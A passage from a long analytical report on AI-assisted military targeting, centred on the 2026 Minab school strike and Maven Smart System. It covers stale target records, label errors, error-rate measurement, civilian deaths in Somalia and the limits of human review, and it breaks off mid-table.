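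Most of the account above therefore rests on unnamed officials, and some of it on summaries of what they told other newsrooms. The secrecy may also do practical harm. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. The people who maintain the other old records could not learn from the interviews either.

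### Whether AI made a difference

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, and much of the evidence supports them. The mistaken label predated Maven Smart System, and the analyst's note got stuck between two databases, which can happen without machine learning. In May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The embassy had moved in 1996, but US databases still listed its old address, and the planners thought they were aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency. Kaine's letter refers to "preselected lists", which suggests the school was a listed target before the war began. A chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

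EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that attributed a larger role to the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven Smart System took in the old record and recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day. People involved in the military's internal review said that some Central Command staff had trusted the recommendations too much. The platform had also cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

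A recommendation of this kind came from the same entry and would have appeared whether the building held sailors or schoolchildren. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an officer who took it as a second opinion and grew more confident counted one old record twice.

Speed matters because when staff spend hours assembling a list, somebody may open the image and notice a playground. But slower work doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct the record. Several people reviewed the Minab building over the years, with no software rushing them, and left the entry unchanged.

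Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. So the previous version either lacked these checks or performed them poorly, and officials thought it sensible to build them into the software.

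On the public evidence, the neglected record caused the strike, and reliance on Maven probably made the error less likely to be noticed. It is impossible to tell how much less likely without knowing what the staff saw on their screens. Bloomberg's sources say people trusted a recommendation too much, while CNN's say commanders knew the data was old and went ahead. If CNN's version is closer to the truth, commanders might well have ignored a better flag in Maven too.

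The new checks also have a gap because Maven Smart System cannot correct the authoritative databases. An analyst may discover through Maven that a factory has become a clinic, but unless someone also updates the DIA's entry, the old label can return with the next import or reach planners through another system.

### Expiry dates that block a strike

A workable rule would give every target record an expiry date and take the record off strike lists once that date had passed. The right period depends on how fast things of that kind change:

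longest acceptable age ≈ share of outdated records the force will tolerate ÷ share that become outdated per unit of time

The table uses invented rates of change and a tolerance of 1%.

| Target | Share that change | Longest acceptable age |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.1% a year | 10 years |
| Building on a base | 2% a year | 6 months |
| Parked missile launcher | 10% an hour | 6 minutes |

A force can estimate how quickly its records go out of date by re-examining a random sample of old ones. If 55 of 300 ten-year-old labels turned out to be wrong, about 2% had gone out of date each year. The force should also accept a lower chance that a record is out of date where a mistake would kill many civilians. If it accepted only a 0.1% chance, the record of a building on a base would expire after about 18 days.

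A record's age must be counted from the date of the newest image or report that a person has compared with the label. Otherwise anyone can renew a record by opening and saving it. When the record expires, its icon should fade but stay on the map, since old information is still useful for deciding where to look. The target returns to the strike list only after someone has compared a new image with the one used for the original label, looked for signs of civilian use and filed the evidence. A note of doubt in any connected tool, such as the 2019 note, should make the record expire at once.

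CNN's account shows why a warning is not enough. The reports describe warnings that covered Iranian targets in general. Such a warning applies equally to a school and a pier, so a commander who needs targets that night has to accept or ignore all of it. Commanders will sometimes have good reason to strike on an expired record, so the rule needs a narrow exception that requires a named officer and a written reason, and covers only one target at a time.

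A force can manage this work if it keeps it up during peacetime. Checking 10,000 buildings every six months takes about 55 checks a day, or seven analysts if each check takes an hour. If the force leaves all 10,000 until war is near, 50 analysts working ten hours a day would need 20 days. A rule like this also depends on databases that can pass corrections to one another, which is why the years of delay to MARS matter.

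Some of the checking could be automated. Targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software might compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would be inexpensive and is promising, but an enemy could mark a barracks as a school on a public map. A mismatch between the list and the map should therefore require a check rather than remove the target from the list.

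Commanders could reasonably object that waiting for a new image can lose the target, since a headquarters full of officers on the first morning of a war may be empty by the second. Valuable sites should therefore be checked before the war, when there is time, while little is lost by waiting to strike a minor building at the edge of a compound.

### Labels in training data

Training data can be wrong in the same ways as other records. When a labeller draws a box around an object and types "truck", the developer's program treats the label as correct. It also treats everything outside the boxes as background, so if the labeller misses a launcher, training teaches the model to ignore launchers that look like it.

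Consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than scattered ones, because the model learns them as a rule, whereas thousands of correct examples limit the harm from scattered mistakes. If the labelling instructions do not explain how to tell a fuel truck from a missile carrier, all the labellers may make the same wrong choice. Using two labellers for each image helps only where their errors are independent. If each misses one truck in ten at random, both will miss the same truck about one time in a hundred, but both will miss most of the trucks under good camouflage netting.

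Wrong labels also distort test scores. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score 95%. A model that had learned the labellers' errors could score 100%, and a tester comparing the scores would choose it over the more accurate model.

Old target records can also get into the training data. Labelling images by hand is expensive, so a developer may be tempted to label them automatically from an existing database. A 2020 image of the Minab school would then enter the training set labelled as a naval facility. With enough such images, the model would learn to associate playgrounds with naval facilities and could mislabel schools that were never in the database.

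Analysts' clicks are another source of training data. In Somalia, the Maven team retrained its models on detections that analysts had marked as wrong. If a developer also treats accepted detections as correct labels, every detection that a tired analyst accepts without looking becomes training data for the next version.

To trace such errors, a developer has to store each label with the original image, the labeller's name, the date, the version of the instructions and a list of the models trained on that label. Correcting the label does not correct those models. Removing the influence of a few images from a trained model is difficult, so developers usually retrain it.

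### Who owns the data and the outputs

An armed force can keep such records only if its contracts entitle it to them. The contract determines which of the images, labels, trained model, model outputs and analysts' corrections a company owns. A force that has the right to use a model but not to see its training data cannot find out which regions the images came from. If a force changes supplier and does not own the labels and corrections, it may have to pay for them again.

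NGA officials told GAO in 2026 that they had struggled to work out which data and intellectual property rights the Maven programme needed to keep future contracts open to competition. They held a two-day meeting about this with lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, but still wanted more training afterwards. Their later contracts have more specific terms on data ownership. These officials run the computer-vision programme, so their remarks do not show what rights the government has in Palantir's platform.

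Maven's early contracts also lacked well-defined requirements, because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. As a result, officials could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. The haste had some justification in 2017, when nobody knew what such models could do, but it is harder to justify nine years later.

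Contracts need separate terms for the rights to a model's outputs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assessed damage from storms and other disasters using aerial images, but it had not obtained the rights to share the results with federal and state partners. Its officials also found that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier about these problems but did not document them, and FEMA renewed the contract for another 12 months before retiring the system. Other FEMA staff on the same contract could have relied on the model without learning of its weaknesses, much as the planners in 2026 never saw the note from 2019.

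Some officials on the more mature projects argued that the government should prioritize owning data over owning algorithms. They are probably right for systems that must move between regions, because models go out of date quickly, while well-labelled images of a region can be used to train later models. But suppliers charge for data rights, and some may refuse to sell them. GAO closely examined only 13 purchases, not chosen at random, so its report shows that these problems occur but not how often. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and the Pentagon agreed.

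### Sharing with allies

Secrecy rules restrict sharing even where contracts allow it. American reports carry markings that show which countries may see them, and some markings prohibit passing a report on without permission from the agency that produced it. When software combines several reports, the result must normally carry the strictest marking among them. One secret intercept can therefore keep an ally from seeing a judgment based mostly on commercial photographs.

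Staff can get round this by leaving out the secret part or sending only the conclusion. The American corps that helped Ukraine in 2022 passed on "points of interest", which are easy to share on their own. But if the sender removes the date and source to protect a satellite or an informant, the recipient gets a location with no indication of its age. A date rounded to the week, an expiry time and a neutral identifier would reveal little about the source, but would let the ally see when the information was too old and when two points came from the same report.

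Corrections also have to reach allies. If the United States learns that a site has become a school, it has to know which allies hold the old record, and each ally has to find every copy it has made. This is more important because NATO has a separate version of Maven Smart System, and a correction in the American system will not necessarily reach it.

### Commercial and personal data

Licences limit what armed forces may do with data they buy. A satellite company may let an army view its images but not share them with an ally or train a model on them. Staff who upload such images to a shared platform can break the licence without noticing, unless each image is labelled with its permitted uses.

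Personal data raises legal questions too. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available location data. American limits of this kind mainly protect people in the United States and Americans abroad. They offer far less protection to a foreign citizen abroad whose phone records are used in a model to assess whether he is a fighter.

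Privacy rules can also conflict with the need to keep a record of where intelligence came from. Suppose an agency has to delete a set of phone records after five years. The conclusion an analyst drew from them, such as "home of a militant", may stay in a database much longer, and nobody can check it once the records are gone. When the agency deletes the evidence, it should also delete the conclusion or confirm it from other evidence.

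Analysts can make better use of public information with few such compromises. Since the Minab strike, the US military has added more open-source material to its targeting process to show civilian activity around a target. According to Semafor, a fair amount of public information already showed a school at the site. Analysts could have looked it up without secret sources or anyone's private data.

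## Measuring error rates in each region and source

Wrong labels in test data can make measured error rates inaccurate, and nobody has a complete record of what is where in a war zone to check the labels against. A force can still estimate its system's error rate in each region, but the estimate depends on what it uses as ground truth and which images it checks. Some kinds of error are also much harder to count than others.

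### Choosing the ground truth

| Ground truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Experts study the same image again, with more time | A launcher hidden from the camera is hidden from the experts too |
| A sharper image or another sensor, from about the same time | The vehicle may have moved, and such pairs of images cover few places |
| The force's own vehicles, parked at known spots | Exact, but the vehicles and hiding places differ from the enemy's |
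| A visit on the ground | Accurate but late, and possible only where the force can go |

Testing a model on parked vehicles is the best way to find out how many objects it misses, because the testers know where every vehicle is. Ground visits provide better evidence about a real enemy. A careful tester would use both methods and report the results separately.

The people who label the ground truth should not see the model's detections first. If testers build the ground truth from detections that analysts accepted, it will contain no launchers that the model missed, so measured recall will be 100% however bad the model is. Strikes also make poor ground truth, because testers can seldom tell from a burnt-out truck what it was carrying or who was driving it.

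### One model, two base rates

Suppose a force has located 100,000 vehicles in each of two regions and uses a model to pick out the missile launchers. In both regions, the model has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate (the share of other vehicles it wrongly marks as launchers) of 5%.

| | Region A: 1,000 launchers | Region B: 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers marked | 900 | 90 |
| Launchers missed | 100 | 10 |
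| Other vehicles marked | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Other vehicles not marked | 94,050 | 94,905 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 1.8% |

The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A test set made up half of launchers is convenient to build, and this model's precision on it would be 95%. A supplier could quote that figure honestly, but an analyst in region B would find that 98 of every 100 vehicles the model marked were not launchers. To raise precision in region B to 50%, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%.

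Testers should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate, and recalculate precision for each region using a rough estimate of how common launchers are there. Overall accuracy would mislead them, since a program that never marked anything would classify 99% of the vehicles in region A correctly, while this model gets 95% right.

### Counting what the model missed

Measuring precision takes little work. An expert who checks a random sample of 300 of region A's 5,850 marked vehicles will find about 46 launchers, which puts precision at 15%, plus or minus four percentage points.

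The missed launchers are scattered among 94,150 unmarked vehicles. A random sample of 1,000 of those vehicles would contain about one missed launcher on average, so chance would strongly affect the result. The table assumes that the testers already know the model found 900 launchers.

| Missed launchers in the sample | Chance of this result | Implied total missed | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
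| 0 | 35% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 94 | 91% |
| 2 | 20% | 188 | 83% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 282 or more | 76% or less |

A tester who found exactly one missed launcher in a random sample of 1,000 vehicles could say with 95% confidence only that recall was between about 63% and nearly 100%. Estimating the number of misses to within half its value would take roughly 15,000 random checks, or 125 hours at 30 seconds a vehicle. In region B, nine out of ten samples of 1,000 would contain no missed launchers.

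Testers can do better by concentrating their checks where misses are likely. Suppose 70 of region A's 100 missed launchers are among 5,000 vehicles that scored just below the threshold. A thousand random checks in that group would find about 14, which the testers could multiply by five to estimate the group's total. The other 30 launchers are among 89,150 vehicles with low scores. These may well be the best camouflaged, so testers also have to check some of that group at random, even though most of those checks will find nothing.

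Another approach uses a second, independent search, much as biologists estimate fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a later catch:

total launchers ≈ found by the model × found by the other search ÷ found by both

If the model finds 80 launchers, a radar search finds 60 and 48 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 and the model's estimated recall is 80%. Launchers that neither search can find make the recall estimate too high. If another 30 are hidden in tunnels, for example, the true recall is 62%.

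The example assumes that testers start with a list of vehicles, which makes their task easier. A launcher under good netting may never get onto such a list. Testers then have to sample pieces of land instead, most of which are empty.

### What 300 clean checks prove

If a random sample contains no errors, statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

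highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks

300 checks without an error suggest that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 checks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The rule is useful for checking, say, whether image dates survived a transfer between databases, but it's easy to misuse when estimating missed launchers. If a sample of 300 unmarked vehicles in region A includes no launchers, then launchers probably make up less than 1% of the unmarked vehicles there. But 1% of the 94,150 unmarked vehicles is about 940 missed launchers, which would mean a recall of only 49%. The model as described misses 100 launchers, and a sample of 300 would include none of them 73% of the time.

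The rule fails if the sample isn't random, for instance because testers checked whichever images were clearest. It also requires independent checks. Three hundred video frames of ten trucks amount to about ten checks, so the error rate could be as high as 26% even if every frame is clean. The rule assumes that checkers notice every error, and if they notice only half, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. It applies only when the checks find no errors, and one error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Error rates can also change over time, so a clean result from July is weak evidence about the rate in January.

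Sampling only what a system has marked is a common mistake. The Israeli army's check of names on Lavender's list could be used to estimate what share of them were militants, but not how many militants the system had missed.

### Splitting the results

A force that wants separate figures for six regions, three sensors, four seasons and ten kinds of object has 720 combinations to test. Testing each with 100 confirmed objects would take 72,000 objects, and a recall of 90% would still be uncertain by about six percentage points either way. With 20 objects per combination, the margin would be 13 points.

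No force will fill every cell of that table. It can test most thoroughly where it expects to strike most or where a mistake would do most harm, and mark the remaining cells "untested". Filling them with the overall average would hide the differences the table is meant to show. Statistical models can estimate an empty cell from similar ones, such as winter in a neighbouring region, but somebody then has to justify treating them as similar.

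Testers should also keep all images of the test sites out of the training data. If images of one airbase appear in both the training and test sets, the model may score well by recognising the airbase. With 720 results, around 36 will fall outside their 95% margins by chance, so an unusually good or bad result needs a second test on new images.

The same approach works for text and speech. To measure precision, a linguist takes a random sample of claims from machine-written summaries and checks each against the original. To measure recall, another linguist reads a random set of documents without seeing the summaries and lists what a commander needed to know. The testers then count how much of it the software left out. Measuring recall this way is slow, but checking the claims in a summary does not reveal what the summary omits.

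### Comparing the model with analysts

A recall of 80% may be poor if analysts do the task almost perfectly, but excellent if they fail half the time. In the best-known public comparison, a Maven model identified 60% of objects and analysts identified 84%. A fair comparison requires both to work on the same images, without the analysts seeing the model's boxes. The ground truth also has to come from a source other than the analysts, because using their majority opinion would bias the comparison in their favor.

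Two recall figures also leave out how far the errors overlap. Suppose a test set contains 500 launchers.

| | Model finds it | Model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts find it | 380 | 60 |
| Analysts miss it | 20 | 40 |

The analysts' recall is 88% and the model's is 80%, but the model found 20 launchers that the analysts missed, which brings their combined recall to 92%. A commander who stopped using the model because its recall is lower would miss those 20 launchers.

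A developer can raise a model's recall just by lowering the threshold, so the comparison should hold false alarms equal, or at least report them. It should also account for time, since an analyst with ten minutes per image will perform differently from one with ten seconds.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that detections scored around 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Testers sort detections into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share that proved correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

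calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of detections in the band × gap between average score and share correct)

Here is an invented set of 1,000 detections from a new region.

| Average score in the band | Detections | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 30% | 30 points |
| 0.80 | 400 | 50% | 30 points |
| 0.95 | 200 | 70% | 25 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 25, or 29 points. The experimental Air Force model with 90% confidence and about 25% accuracy had a gap of about 65 points.

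Developers can correct the scores without retraining the model by using the table to convert them, so that an old 0.80 becomes 0.50 in this region. This requires labeled data from the region. The converted scores match how often detections there are correct, but the conversion doesn't help the model find anything new, since the order of the detections stays the same.

Pooling regions can make a poorly calibrated model look perfectly calibrated. If detections scored 0.80 are right 95% of the time in one region and 65% in another, and each region supplies half of them, the combined accuracy is 80%, which matches the score. Analysts who relied on that score would trust detections too little in the first region and too much in the second.

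### Watching for drift

Test results go out of date, so a force has to keep measuring a model's error rates after it starts using the model. Probasco recounts that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked closely with the developers to improve it. The corps and its suppliers ran 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to coincide with exercises. But finding the problem depended on soldiers noticing it, and a season can change well within 90 days.

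A more reliable method is to check a small random sample every week. Suppose a model's precision is normally 80% and an expert checks 50 of its detections each week. About 40 should be correct. If the force investigates whenever 34 or fewer are correct, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks and a 90% chance of catching a fall to 60% in the first week. A fall to 75% has only a 16% chance of triggering an investigation in any given week.

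This monitors only precision. To monitor recall, the force can park a few of its own vehicles at known locations and check whether the model keeps detecting them.

Software can also track measures that need no labels, such as the number of detections per square kilometre, the spread of confidence scores and the brightness of the images. Changes in these measures are useful warnings, but their cause can be unclear. If detections halve in a week, the enemy may have left, or snow may be causing the model to miss targets. Rerunning the model on an old test set can't show which explanation is right, because the old images don't reflect the new conditions. It can only show whether an update has broken the software.

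### Estimates with few or no local labels

Local labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy in a new place without them. Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

| Method | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Take the model's mean score as its accuracy | The scores are still calibrated in the new region |
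| Average thresholded confidence | On old data, find the score that as many images exceed as the model gets right, then count how many exceed it in the new region | Scores still relate to errors as before |
| Agreement between models | Run several models and treat disagreement as a sign of error | The models don't make the same mistakes |
| Reweighting | Combine old results by type of scene, in the new region's proportions | Only the mix of scenes has changed |

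Average confidence would have put the Air Force model's accuracy at 90%. The thresholded version is better because it corrects for overconfidence on the old data, but it can still fail if the model is more overconfident in the new region. Comparing how often models agree is appealing because a force often has several models already, but models trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

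A related method estimates the base rate from the number of vehicles a model marks:

base rate ≈ (share marked − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In region A the model marks 5.85% of vehicles, and the formula correctly gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%. If the false-alarm rate were actually 6%, the model would mark 6.84%, and the formula, which still assumes 5%, would give 2.2%. A one-percentage-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate would therefore more than double the estimated number of launchers.

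No calculation can remove the need for some assumption. Suppose an army replaces half the launchers in a region with decoys that look identical from above. The images, the scores and the agreement between models would stay the same while precision halved, and only evidence from outside the images could reveal the difference.

A few human labels help a great deal in estimating accuracy in a new region, provided they come from a random sample there. In a method called prediction-powered inference, testers use a second model to classify every detection as correct or incorrect, then use human checks to correct its bias. Suppose the second model classifies 70% of 10,000 detections as correct. Experts check a random 200 of them and find that 60% are correct, while the model had classified 72% of the same 200 as correct. The model overestimated accuracy by 12 points on the sample, so the corrected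 estimate for all 10,000 is 58%.

This method doesn't require the second model to be accurate, which makes it the most promising of these methods for military use. The number of human checks it saves depends on how closely the second model agrees with the experts. If they disagreed on 18% of the sample, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 280 human checks without the method, a modest improvement. The method also still requires the experts' labels to be correct.

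Methods without labels are therefore good for deciding where to check first, but not for telling a commander that a model is 85% accurate. If the models disagree far more in one province than in the next, that province should get the first 200 checks.

### NGA's claim to match human performance

NGA writes that Maven has helped combatant commands with several key objectives, including improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". These are three separate tasks, and a model might follow a truck through an hour of video better than a tired analyst but still be worse at telling a launcher from a crane. The statement includes no test, region, sensor or error rate, and it isn't clear whether the models have met the objective or only moved towards it.

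The claim may be true for some tasks. Models have improved since analysts outscored one in the published test, and few analysts can search a whole province. But readers cannot check the claim, and it would not justify relying on a model in a particular region.

When The Cipher Brief asked NGA's then director, Frank Whitworth, how the agency was progressing with AI, he said "We all want a report card" and gave one figure, an 80% improvement in latency (the delay before a result) in one year. He gave no error rate, although he called positive identification a "no-fail mission". He explained that the task is hard because an object NGA has to identify from space may fill 0.02% of the camera's view, compared with about 80% for a face at an airport passport gate.

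Other public figures also measure volume or speed. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that one targeting cell cut its timeline from hours to minutes in an exercise. Neither figure measures accuracy, since both would improve if analysts accepted every box without looking.

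Official oversight has not publicly filled the gap. The full evaluation of Maven by the Department of War OIG and NGA's own inspector general is classified, but the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises it. The inspectors examined how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its work and delivered it to the military, not how accurate it was. They found significant progress, in line with department policy, but no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities. The summary contains no accuracy figures.

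NGA has probably measured more than it publishes. According to MeriTalk, it has accredited two models, one from Maven, under a scheme with criteria for accuracy and reliability. Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that a certain camouflage netting cut recall by half would use it. It would be much less risky to publish how many regions and sensors NGA has tested, how it chose the ground truth and whether the models beat analysts in all of those regions or just some.

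*Sensing the Threat* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, argues that computer vision is technically mature and that failing to use it more is a strategic vulnerability. This may be right for ships in well-photographed ports. But maturity describes average performance, and a force about to enter an unfamiliar region needs the error rate for that region.

### Scarlet Dragon

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practise finding and identifying possible targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing on them. The exercises start with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets.

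The comparison between the corps' 20 or so people and the 2003 Iraq targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from this series. It compares output and, taken literally, means that each person in the corps did the work of a hundred. Probasco set out to explain how the corps and its suppliers built the system, and her paper doesn't give the share of targets that either cell got wrong. Erik Kurilla, the general who championed the project, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, so people naturally remember efficiency.

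The two cells also did different jobs. One used the computers and satellites of 2003 against a real army that was hiding and shooting back, while the other worked on practice targets. Some of the 2,000 may have done work that the exercise left out or that software companies now do elsewhere.

Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. With 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

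An exercise is well suited to measuring accuracy because the organisers know where every practice target is. They could add decoys, farm lorries and a school bus, then count how many targets the cell missed and how many harmless vehicles it selected. The corps may have done this, but no such results are public.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Because the Pentagon publishes so little about accuracy, the monitoring group Airwars looked at what happened to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after Maven reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, a date taken from Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

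| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

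The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that the risk per strike increased, because it is based on about nine such strikes before and a little over 30 after. Even if the risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap of that size roughly a quarter of the time.

Looser rules for strikes are an obvious rival explanation. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The Intercept (2019) reported that strikes also needed less vetting by other agencies.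 The study itself lists the looser rules, approval by lower-ranking officers and wider use of private contractors as other factors.

The timing suggests that the rules mattered a lot. There were 14 US airstrikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, according to The Intercept and, for 2017, Amnesty figures in the Mail & Guardian. The number more than doubled in 2017, although Maven arrived only in December of that year. Maven could have contributed to the later growth, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

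The study's "before" period also mixes about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would be fairer because the same rules would apply throughout, but the "before" period would then be only nine months long and contain few strikes. Researchers could also check whether civilian deaths rose in any country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was absent.

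The comparison also does not show which strikes used the software, and the number that did is classified. The special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected Maven at first, so some strikes in the "after" period were probably carried out without it.

Another problem is that the study's death counts presumably include weakly sourced reports. Airwars grades a report of civilian harm "fair" if it has at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed US action nearby, and "weak" if it has a single source. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths in incidents that it grades fair or that the US has confirmed. The study's two minimums add up to 104 for four years alone. The comparison is worth repeating without the weaker reports.

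The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, and the count can change when a different group does the counting or when the search becomes more or less thorough. Strikes are also difficult to attribute. An analysis carried by Hiiraan Online questions why a general reference to international partners should be enough to attribute a strike to the United States but not to other forces active in Somalia.

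The military's own figures are not a better ground truth. By early 2020, US Africa Command had admitted two civilian deaths in more than a decade, and has since raised the total to five. Researchers found that it had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. A spokesman said the command lacked access to areas held by the militant group al-Shabab and had other ways to assess claims. Bolduc also said that any man of military age seen with suspected militants in certain areas counted as a legitimate target, which would keep some dead civilians out of the official total.

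Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, and it is a fair reply to officials who say that such tools protect civilians. He doesn't claim that Maven caused more deaths, and the study does not establish that it did. But the data could not have revealed a moderate benefit either. If looser rules raised the risk per strike by 80% and Maven cut it by 20%, the share of strikes harming civilians would still have risen from one in seven to about one in five, which is close to the actual rise.

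In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them, according to Airwars. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes with acknowledged AI assistance. Central Command later said it "did not know", which suggests that it may not record when AI contributes to a strike. If Central Command logged the model, version and confidence score for every target, its analysts could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same month and under the same rules.

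## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A test can show how often a machine is wrong, but the number of errors that reach a commander also depends on the people who check its outputs. In the simplest model,

errors left over = outputs × machine's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

If 100 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors miss 20, while reviewers who catch 20% miss 80.

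The two rates in the formula affect each other, because people tend to check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model can therefore lead to more mistakes. If an update halves the error rate to 5% but reviewers relax so much that they catch only half the errors, 25 errors per 1,000 outputs get through instead of 20. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that separate scores for AI and humans don't settle whether AI outperforms error-prone humans, because the two produce the result together.

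A second reviewer, like a second labeller, helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of errors would together miss only four of every 100 errors.

The formula also leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject and the objects that the machine never marked.

### Four forms of review

Officials use "human review" for several different jobs, and each needs different information.

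| Form of review | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer needs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each output | Accepts or rejects every detection, translation or summary | The original image, recording or document, with its date | Anything the machine did not mark |
| Checking a sample | Examines a random selection and estimates the error rate | The same originals, plus ground truth | Errors outside the sample |
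| Supervising a running system | Watches the outputs and stops the system if something looks wrong | The system's known limits, signs of drift and a control that works | Errors that look normal or happen too fast |
| Approving a final decision | Decides whether to strike | The sources behind the judgment, their age, any doubts, and who else is nearby | Errors that a summary conceals |

Checking a sample of outputs measures errors but removes very few of them. If 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, a sample of 100 outputs will contain about ten. A reviewer who catches eight of those leaves 92 errors in the full set. The sample protects people only if a bad result leads someone to stop the system or check the remaining outputs.

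How well people can supervise an AI system depends on how fast it acts. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because people trust the machine too readily and have too little time to intervene. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that acts before anyone can read the screen, but less so for a model that searches satellite images overnight and leaves its detections in a queue, since a supervisor can stop the queue before any harm occurs.

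Officials mostly promise that a human will give final approval. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if officials keep this promise, a wrong label can go unnoticed, because a commander can approve a strike without checking what the building is.

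The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced in July 2026 by three House members from both parties, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch many errors that a vision model makes on its own. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated entry in the target database was itself a non-AI source. Such a rule needs to specify how recent the second source must be and require that it not share an origin with the first.

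### How much time each target gets

Workload sets an upper limit on how carefully anyone can check:

average time per target = number of reviewers × working time of each ÷ number of targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, or one about every 86 seconds. The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public, and neither is the number of targets prepared before the war. The table uses invented staffing levels and 12-hour shifts to show how much these two unknowns matter.

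| Reviewers | Time per target if they review all 1,000 that day | Time per target if they reviewed 700 before the war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 24 minutes |
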